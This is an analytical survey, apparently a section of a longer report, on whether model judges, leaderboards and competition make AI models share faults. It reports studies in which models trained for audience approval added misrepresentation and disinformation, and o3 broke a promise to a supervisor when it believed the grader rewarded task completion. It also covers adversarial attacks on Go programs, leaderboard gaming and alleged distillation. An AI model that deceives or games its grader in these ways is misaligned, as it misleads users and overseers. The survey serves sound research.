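Qiu and colleagues followed two models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, through the stages of post-training. The embedding distance between the models' answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training, then to 0.164 after reinforcement learning. However, the answers' openings, endings and use of headings grew further apart. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, and GPT models judged some of the preference data for Tülu 3 and for one version of Olmo 3. A shared judge could have contributed to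 the convergence, but Qiu and colleagues did not test this.

The stage at which variety collapses depends on the training data and the order of training, according to Qiu and colleagues' summary of *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). That paper studied 13 versions of Olmo 3 that had gone through different combinations of stages and learned from different teachers.

Post-training also makes models less like people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict the choices of about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo usually did slightly worse than the base models, and in the Qwen family the gap grew with each generation. The post-trained models' more predictable output did not fully explain the effect.

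But models that become less like people don't necessarily become more like one another. Further training on human choices also had the opposite effect, making a model called Centaur better at predicting people's behaviour in new experiments. The effect of post-training evidently depends on what developers train a model to imitate or reward it for doing.

Training could narrow several good answers to the one a judge prefers. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and found that reward models and model judges agreed less with people when people considered the answers about equally good. Some of that drop is inevitable because the answers differ less in quality. Still, a consistent preference for one of several equally good answers adds up over repeated training. If a model uses each of four metaphors 25% of the time, and every round of training doubles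 the odds of the one the judge prefers, that metaphor appears in 91% of answers after five rounds.

If two developers used judges with the same preferences, their models would come to favour the same answers, even if neither developer copied the other's text. If the judges' preferences differed, training would make the models' answers less alike. The same could happen with human judges, who may also share preferences. Peter and colleagues compared models only before and after all of post-training, so their results can't separate the influence of a peer model from that of human ratings or company policy.

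### When a shared answer is a shared fault

A popular answer can be harmless, like the river metaphor, or right but incomplete, like recommending only renewable energy. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) found in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. The standard answers can all be correct. Peter and colleagues point out that narrowing can be an improvement, because training that removes toxic or false answers also reduces variety.

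Similarity scores don't distinguish these cases from a shared mistake. An embedding model would probably score "Take this medicine with food" and "never take this medicine with food" as similar because they share a topic and most of their words, but following the wrong one could be dangerous. Two models could also describe a drug in different words and both leave out the same interaction. Tieman and Markou's study of 38 models did find a link between similar text and shared errors on unrelated tests, but it was weak.

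For open-ended questions, the closest thing to a blind spot is a good answer that hardly any model gives. Suppose three assistants choose their answers independently, and each mentions rent reform in 5% of its answers on homelessness. Someone who asks all three has only a 14% chance of hearing about it. If each mentioned it 40% of the time, the chance would be 78%. The correlation between the models' answers is zero in both cases, so measuring it would not reveal the problem.

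To find such omissions, researchers need a list of what good answers should include, which they can compare with the models' answers. Peter and colleagues used the models' answers from before post-training as their starting point. This shows which topics post-training made rarer, but experts would still have to decide which were worth keeping, and this method would miss anything the original models left out.

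## Does competition itself push models towards the same faults?

Competition can leave models with the same faults, but there is little evidence that they acquire those faults from their opponents. The better-documented causes are training methods that never expose a fault and audiences that reward it. The clearest example comes from the board game Go, where the rules determine the winner, so a judge's bias can't explain a fault that several programs share.

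### A shared weakness in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The strongest programs learn by playing huge numbers of games against themselves, which is called self-play, and they search through possible continuations before each move. KataGo, the strongest program that anyone can download, plays far better than any human.

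In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker only to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy, which couldn't learn from its losses. The attacker first won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After the researchers blocked that, a new attacker learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then captured. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often didn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture.

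The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one step of its search). It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker otherwise played badly, and amateurs beat it.

The attack also worked on programs by other teams. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs and should almost never beat either program. Human players did better because they could adapt. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same researcher also beat Leela Zero, and other players have since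 used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

This might look like a fault that spread from one program to the next, but the programs had not trained against one another. They learned by self-play, using much the same method as DeepMind's AlphaZero. (FineArt's code isn't public, but it probably works the same way.)

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They trained a new program entirely on its own games, using a different type of neural network from KataGo's. An adapted version of the ring attack beat it in 78% of games, and the original attacker, which had never played it before, won 2.5%. The fault therefore appeared without any contact with a peer. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only its equal may gain little from exploring unusual positions. They haven't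 ruled out a more general weakness of neural networks.

Once a program did face the attack in training, it learned quickly. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings, and the original attacker soon won almost no games. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the updated program. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo, and also ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other, but new attacks beat every defence.

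| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions in training, December 2023 | A different trick, in which KataGo gives away stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same | Adapted ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with more such positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
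| Same | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round experiment, KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games against each attacker it trained against, yet it lost to variations that a human would find no harder. The training helped somewhat. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits and 4% when it used 4,096.

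### Playing oneself or playing others

Rock-paper-scissors shows how self-play can fail. Suppose a player trains only against its latest version. If that version always plays rock, the player learns to play paper, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. It beats its previous version every time but never gets better against anyone else. Training against all its earlier versions would push it towards an even mix of the three moves, which nobody can exploit.

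Go has a cycle of this kind: the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Training against old versions can stop a program from forgetting how to answer a trick, but KataGo's earlier versions would probably not have exposed this weakness, because none of them had learned to attack a ring.

Outside opponents help if at least one of them can exploit the fault. If each of ten opponents independently has a 10% chance of being able to exploit it, there is a 65% chance that at least one can. If all ten learned by the same method and have the same blind spot, the chance may be close to zero. For this reason, a league of KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo might not have fixed the ring problem. Both Go papers suggest training against a population of different strategies, but neither tested it.

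Opponents matter less in contests between chatbots, because a rival chatbot only answers the same prompt and doesn't look for weaknesses. Suppose a judge would score a model's answer 8 without a certain fault and 6 with it. Against a rival that scores 7, the answer wins without the fault and loses with it, so the model can learn to avoid the fault. Against a rival that scores 5, both versions win, and against one that scores 9, both lose. The rival's score therefore affects whether the model can learn to avoid the fault, but it never makes the faulty answer do better than the clean one.

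Most of the evidence about language models concerns skill. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) found that self-play raised an agent's average win rate against four opponents more than training against a weaker or a stronger player did. The agent made a balanced mix of good and bad moves to learn from when it played an equal. A high average doesn't rule out a blind spot, though, since KataGo had an excellent record despite having one. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) adds that self-play without human data may not produce a model that works well with people, partly because its language can drift from theirs.

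*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested a model trained by reinforcement learning to play a hide-and-seek game. The model averaged 33 to 38 points out of a possible 50 per match against an opponent that followed a simple rule, but −9 to −18 against GPT-5.4. The paper has no matching results from before training, so the gap shows only that success against one opponent is a poor guide to success against another. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in preliminary runs, a model with a single training opponent often settled on a narrow range of strategies, whereas several different opponents kept its strategies varied.

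None of these studies measured whether a model came to share its opponent's errors, and a search found no experiments from 2026 that vary the opponent and measure shared errors. Arena Learning changed its smaller model's opponents, but it reported ratings rather than shared errors, and it also trained the model on the opponents' answers. A clean test would train copies of one model against different opponents, with the same prompts and judge, and tell each copy only whether it had won. If opponents pass on faults, each copy's errors should become more like its own opponent's.

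### Competing for customers, votes and attention

An audience can also push models towards a fault, even if the models never compete with each other. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles, with 1,024 of each for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each item, a model wrote two competing messages, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different personalities, who each chose between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the message that most of the simulated people preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on the messages.

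GPT-4o checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content. The table shows how often it found them before training and after the second version.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
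| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models got worse on four of the five measures. The exception was disinformation in posts, where Qwen's rate almost tripled and Llama's fell by more than a quarter. Training on the winning messages alone changed every figure in the same direction as in the table. The prompts included instructions to stay truthful, but these didn't prevent the increases.

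In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training, the model described it as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't say so. As El and Zou describe the set-up, the audience saw only the messages and not the facts behind them, so it couldn't penalise an invented detail and may well have liked it. Human participants showed similar tastes, preferring the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's 56.2% of the time.

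Winning and deception are less consistently linked than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. In sales, Qwen's win rate against its untrained version barely changed (by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, depending on how it was trained), yet it misrepresented products more often. Some of the increase may therefore come from fine-tuning a model on its own messages, regardless of which messages won.

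Each message in the experiment also competed with another by the same model, rather than an opponent's. The experiment shows that two companies' models can pick up some of the same faults from the same audience without any contact. But that audience was GPT-4o-mini, so the two models also shared a judge. The experiment doesn't show whether the two models made false claims about the same products.

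### Competing on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena's voters judge models from many developers. If those voters consistently prefer certain traits, every developer that tunes a model to win there has a reason to tune it towards the same traits.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied about 127,000 votes on Compar:IA, a similar site in French. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even chance into 52.6%. The odds were 16.8% higher for more varied vocabulary. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for style, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. The models evidently still differ in style, since the adjustment would have changed little if every developer had already adopted the style that voters like.

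Bold text is mostly harmless, but people also reward some harmful traits. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that raters also favour answers that match the user's views. If developers all optimise for raters' votes, their models could become more sycophantic without learning anything from one another.

Some developers do try to suit the voters. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A developer could do this and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

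The best score in such a test is partly luck. If the scores of 27 equally good versions each have a random error of about 10 points, the highest will on average be about 20 points too high. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the advantage was only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in. It said that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that it is good to help developers find their best model. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's initial response had ignored the incentive to pick the best of many hidden scores.

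Picking the version that voters really prefer could make models more alike, while luck is unlikely to, because it is unrelated to how they behave. "Better" here means better according to those voters, so the organisers' defence does not address the concern about shared faults.

Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer could gain by training on data from Chatbot Arena. They fine-tuned the same Cohere model three times, keeping the amount of training fixed and changing only the share of Chatbot Arena data. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

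| Share of Chatbot Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell slightly. The organisers object that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with a model as its judge, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote on the live site. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the site's. Neither side examined whether the training made the model's answers or errors more like those of other developers' models.

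A company can also tune one version for the contest and release another. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Chatbot Arena ranked second and seemed to specialise in long answers full of emojis. The version Meta released ranked 32nd, so much of what Meta did to win votes never reached the people who used the released model.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, ask whether a shared leaderboard gives every model the same strengths. In their theoretical model, developers divide their effort among skills such as coding and writing, and each tries to maximise its average win rate minus a penalty for effort. Developers who are as good as each other at producing every skill can all settle on the same mix. If their abilities differ enough, they may specialise.

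In one of the paper's examples, two developers compete on two equally important skills, and each gets four times as much from its effort on one skill as its rival does. Each puts all its effort into its stronger skill. It wins two-thirds of the contests in that skill and loses two-thirds in the other. A little more effort on the stronger skill would then raise a developer's win rate just enough to justify the effort, while the same effort on the weaker skill would raise it half as much. In another example, though, two developers with very different abilities end up with almost identical mixes of skills.

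Raman and colleagues then analysed the leaderboard's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026, which cover 422 models from 59 organisations. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth shrank by 53%, and its lead over the fiftieth by 66%. Developers also improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. For every ten extra points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next model gained about five extra points there.

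Their strengths remained different, however. The researchers compared the rating of each developer's best model in eight categories with the rating predicted from its overall strength and the category's average. The profiles formed by these differences were about as similar across developers as profiles shuffled at random. Some developers did cluster, with Google and Meta relatively strong in creative writing and weaker in coding and maths, and OpenAI and Anthropic in a different group. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 were above the prediction in every quarter or below it in every quarter. If each quarter were a coin toss, only about one combination in 500 would stay on the same side for all ten quarters, although some persistence is inevitable when the same model stays a developer's best for several quarters. The profiles became less pronounced later in the period.

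This is the best evidence so far that developers can compete on one leaderboard without producing interchangeable models. Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused either the shrinking gaps or the lasting differences. Because the ratings are relative, a fault that every model has to the same degree cancels out and can't be detected in their data.

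## Do model judges overlook the faults they share?

Without an answer key, a model judge has to rely on what it knows, so it tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself, as several grading experiments show. Fewer experiments have tested what a model learns when such a judge supplies its reward. In the most detailed of these, the trained models picked up few of the judge's individual mistakes, but they turned its doubts about one kind of question into a rule.

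### How a wrong answer gets full marks

To measure the effect on grades, Kim and colleagues replaced the answer keys of their two leaderboards with a judge's own answers. A model's judged accuracy was then the share of questions on which it agreed with the judge. The error in that estimate is

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong).

The first term is the credit a model gets for mistakes it shares with the judge. The second is the penalty it gets for right answers to questions the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and that when it and another model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, or 90% if they are related.

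| Model being judged | Right answers | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, unrelated | 600 | 40 | 96 | 656 |
| Weaker, related | 600 | 40 | 144 | 704 |
| Stronger, unrelated | 900 | 130 | 42 | 812 |

The stronger model actually beats the weaker ones by 300 questions, but in the judge's scores it beats the unrelated one by 156 and the related one by only 108.

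Kim and colleagues found this pattern with real models when they used the most accurate model from each company or architecture as a judge. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated stronger ones. A developer who relied on such a judge would underestimate how much a new model had improved. But these judges never read the answers they marked. A judge that reads an answer and its reasoning might recognise a correct answer that it couldn't have produced.

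Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. Nine judge models read the written answers and marked them right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and, with their similarity measure CAPA, how closely its errors matched each judge's. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice questions and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

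The judges generally gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and marks, adjusted for accuracy, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. Goel and colleagues don't claim that similarity causes the higher marks. To show that, they would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, and they call this an open problem.

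### Favouritism or a hard question?

Judges also tend to favour their own answers, which researchers call self-preference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight current models on 620 questions from practising doctors. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The researchers measured bias as the number of places higher a model ranked its own answer than the other seven did on average. If a model ranked its answer third and the others ranked it fifth on average, the bias is two places.

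All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naming the author of each answer made the average bias slightly smaller, so the judges were probably responding to something in the text. The measure compares judges only with one another, so it can't show who was right. A model might sometimes notice a merit in its own answer that the others miss. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when the paper appeared.

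The bias seems to extend to other models in the judge's family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families choose between answers from those families, but never gave a judge its own answers. Support for a family's answers was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family. A simpler measure, how much each judge preferred its own family to the rest, put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at zero, but this was misleading because the difference largely reflected Qwen's better answers and Yi's worse ones.

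Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to the judge, word for word, as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for predictability, the effect shrank by 61%.

Other recent tests are less consistent. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, found that judges were slightly more lenient towards their own family, though this hardly affected the ranking. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured models from their own family, while Qwen judges were slightly biased against theirs. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores to control for real differences in quality and found no family effect.

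The most serious challenge comes from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026). Earlier studies counted it as self-preference when a judge chose its own wrong answer over another model's right one. But a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is better. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with one from a different model that was also wrong. In one reading test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average 33.5% chance of being the better answer, compared with about 41% for other models' wrong answers.

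In repeats of four earlier studies, this kind of confusion accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. But on a set of open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9b still favoured its own inferior answers by 23 points.

This is reassuring about self-preference but not about shared blind spots. The judges accepted wrong answers to questions they had failed themselves, no matter who wrote the answers. A developer can avoid self-preference by choosing a judge from another company, but that doesn't help with blind spots if the new judge fails the same questions.

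### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on text the judge wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They took two small models without any post-training and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each set of answers. Then they compared the fine-tuned models two at a time, using the two models that had written their training answers as judges.

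The score is the percentage by which a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge exceeds its average win rate under both teachers. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%. The student's win rate under GPT-4o is 10 points higher, which is 20% of the average, so the score is 20%. The table shows the average score for the two students in each contest.

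| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues treat the last row as an exception. But the score detects a bias only when the two judges disagree. If GPT-4o and Llama had the same preferences, they would favour the same student to the same degree, and the score would be close to zero. A low score could therefore mean that neither judge is biased or that both are biased in the same way.

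Much of the leakage came from style. When another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, so they were not favoring them because they recognized them. Leakage also depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher. It fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series, and to 2.8% when the judge was from an older series.

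In one part of the study, GPT-4o and Gemini chose the better of two existing answers instead of writing their own, and the students learned from those choices through DPO. Leakage was only 5.2%, so the students evidently picked up less of a model's preferences from its choices than from its text. But this comparison used only one small model, and a version that was given examples in its prompt but not trained on them scored −2.7%, so leakage of a few points in either direction may be noise.

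A newer test found no leakage. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) trained two small student models as dental hygiene coaches on increasing amounts of text written by Claude. Leakage should have made Claude Sonnet 5.5 grow more generous to the students than GPT-6.1 Sol did, but no quality measure showed this for both students. However, the smallest training set already had 1,000 examples, and students can pick up a teacher's style quickly, so the bias could have been present from the start.

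### Does post-training give judges the same taste as writers?

Post-training makes a model's writing more predictable. If it also made the model prefer predictable writing, model judges would reward the same narrowing that post-training caused in their own writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* using OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two open model families with versions available from each stage of training. Every version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories written by the other family.

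Post-training made the models' stories more predictable, as expected, but barely changed how the models judged stories. Measured by a model from the other family, surprise per token was 7% to 9% lower in OLMo-2's post-trained stories and about 24% lower in Zephyr's. When the post-trained models chose the better of two stories, no model's preference for the more predictable one had grown by more than one percentage point, though growth of about five points can't be ruled out for the pairs that differed most.

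Post-training did damage the judges in another way. As a basic check, the researchers asked them to choose between a story and the same words in random order. All the judges passed when asked which was "better". When asked which was "more creative", the versions without post-training still passed, but every post-trained judge failed. One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. So judges from two separately developed families failed the same test, though not all in the same way.

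The study covers only two families of small models and ten story prompts. No judge read stories from its own family, so the study did not test whether judges favour models from their own family. Its result is compatible with the findings on familiarity, since models may already favour familiar text before post-training.

### What a model learns from a biased judge

Bias in a grade does lasting harm only if it changes the next model. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 814 training runs to see what student models learn from a judge. The students answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An answer scored 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored half a point. Answering therefore had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

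The judge Qwen3.5-9B was too lenient at its normal setting, so the researchers made it accept only answers it was almost certain about. It then rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states. Llama-3.1-8B answered twelve such questions correctly in training, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. The twelve answers earned an average reward of 1/12, far below the half point for "I don't know", so Llama learned to stop answering such questions. On new questions, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it could name before, including Rome for the Roman Empire. It still named the capitals of present-day countries.

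The model could still produce the answers. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the capitals it had refused to name right. The problem didn't show in its overall accuracy and refusal rate, because an equally strict grader that rejected answers at random produced similar figures.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance used a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the true answer key would, and changed only its verdicts on those twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals on new questions when the grader accepted all twelve, and 90% when it rejected them all. The student was also stricter than the judge, refusing most of the former capitals that the judge would have accepted.

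Wrong answers that the judge had accepted spread much less. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only three points, because the student had memorised individual mistakes without learning anything general from them. Leniency still did harm because the student never learned when not to answer, so its existing errors mostly stayed in place. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with the lenient judge, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

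Style spreads more easily, since a model can apply it to any question. In *Blind Spots Travel*, a grader that rewarded long answers made the student's answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small Qwen model on medical questions with different judges but the same marking instructions. The table shows results on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a test of medical advice.

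| Judge during training | HealthBench score | Answers that reached the 4,000-character limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.266 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.310 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.296 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.208 | 97.0% |

All four judges pushed the model towards longer answers, but to very different degrees, so developers who chose different judges would get noticeably different assistants. The extra length wasn't necessary. When the researchers added a length penalty to the training with GPT-4o mini, answers became short again and the score rose to 0.314.

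### Traits that travel through scores alone

A judge might also pass on traits unrelated to the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave judges a favourite animal, such as the elephant, through an instruction or fine-tuning. The students wrote only lists of numbers or invented words, which the judge scored. The students' preferences still moved towards the judge's favourite in 17 of the 46 versions of the experiment that the researchers could analyse. Judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers had similar effects.

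The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. The judge in these experiments was also built from the same model as the student. When Kim and Choi used a judge from another model family, they detected no transfer, apparently because the two models associated the animal with different numbers and syllables. This suggests that a hidden trait is more likely to pass from a judge to closely related models than to a competitor's model. However, the students had fewer than two billion parameters, and a larger experiment might detect a weaker effect between families.

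### Learning to please the grader

As an earlier section described, OpenAI's o3 sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* shows what that can mean with a test in which the model could finish its coding task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when told that the grader rewards honesty |
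|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The models learned these things from invented documents, which also described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader would reward. But when the documents gave opposing preferences to two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' choices changed little during training.

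If a model like this can infer that a judge never checks citations, it can stop checking them on every task, without having to learn the bias one example at a time. Models from two developers that held the same beliefs about a common judge could then develop the same fault, even on tasks the judge had never scored. This remains speculation, since the study tested only one company's models and didn't use a peer model as the judge.

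### A different supervisor teaches more

Developers have a practical reason to avoid supervisors that resemble their own models. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, surpassing the 79.2% of the smaller models that supervised them.

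The gain was bigger when the supervisor and student made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in their accuracy. A supervisor that fails on different questions from its student can supply answers the student lacks.

The students didn't inherit all of their supervisors' errors, either. Goel and colleagues looked at test questions that the smaller supervisor got wrong but the larger model could get right when trained on the true answers. Students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 71.9% of these correctly. Because the supervisor supplied labels to copy and its student was the more capable model, the result may not carry over to a strong judge that scores a weaker model's answers.

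### Would a shared judge align rival models?

Yue and Vance came closest to testing this by training models from two developers, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, with the same judges. The table gives the share of former capitals that each student knew before training but refused to name afterward, with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge at three levels of strictness. Students trained with random rejections said "I don't know" about as often as those trained with the strictest judges.

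| Source of the reward | Qwen student | Llama student |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| Answer key with random rejections | 19% | 50% |
| Judge at its normal, lenient setting | 0% | 0% |
| Judge that accepts 50% of answers | 15% | 88% |
| Judge that accepts 35% of answers | 82% | 98% |

At its strictest, the judge gave both students the same blind spot. The random rejections show that strictness alone explains part of the loss, but not most of it.

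Judges from three other developers caused the same loss. With any of the four judges at the strictest setting, Llama refused to answer 89% to 98% of the questions about former capitals and Qwen refused 53% to 82%. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent this. Two companies could therefore choose different judges and still end up with the same fault. The question may be partly responsible, since "What is the capital of Yugoslavia?" is an odd thing to ask about a country that no longer exists, and a strict human marker might hesitate too. But Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, caused no such loss in either student.

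If several developers used the same judge, and it was biased about a recognisable kind of question or style of answer, their models would probably develop similar faults. The judge is less likely to spread individual factual errors or hidden traits. The students in this experiment memorised individual errors without generalising from them, and Kim and Choi could not detect hidden traits passing between model families.

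Nobody appears to have tested the broader claim that models trained by the same judge share more of their errors than models trained by different judges. Yue and Vance could test this with little change to their design. They would need to compare what share of all mistakes a Llama and a Qwen student have in common when the same judge trained both and when different judges did, using questions neither student had seen.

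## Does learning from a peer's answers pass on its faults?

Models can pick up faults from a peer's answers. When researchers planted a mistake in a teacher model, students trained on its answers went from almost never making the mistake to making it about as often as the teacher did. But this training can also fix more of a student's mistakes than it introduces. Most of the controlled experiments use a teacher and a student from the same model family. The evidence about models from rival companies is weaker, partly because companies seldom disclose whose answers they train on.

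### How often do companies learn from rivals?

Open projects such as Olmo 3 name the models whose answers they train on, but most public information about this practice at commercial developers comes from accusations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

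| Developer | Alleged exchanges | What the developer allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents and the use of software tools |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and account data, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Thirteen million exchanges would be more than five times the number of examples used to train Olmo 3's reasoning version. But an exchange isn't necessarily a training example, and DeepSeek allegedly used Claude partly as a judge. Anthropic's account includes no records that outsiders could check.

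Anthropic later accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

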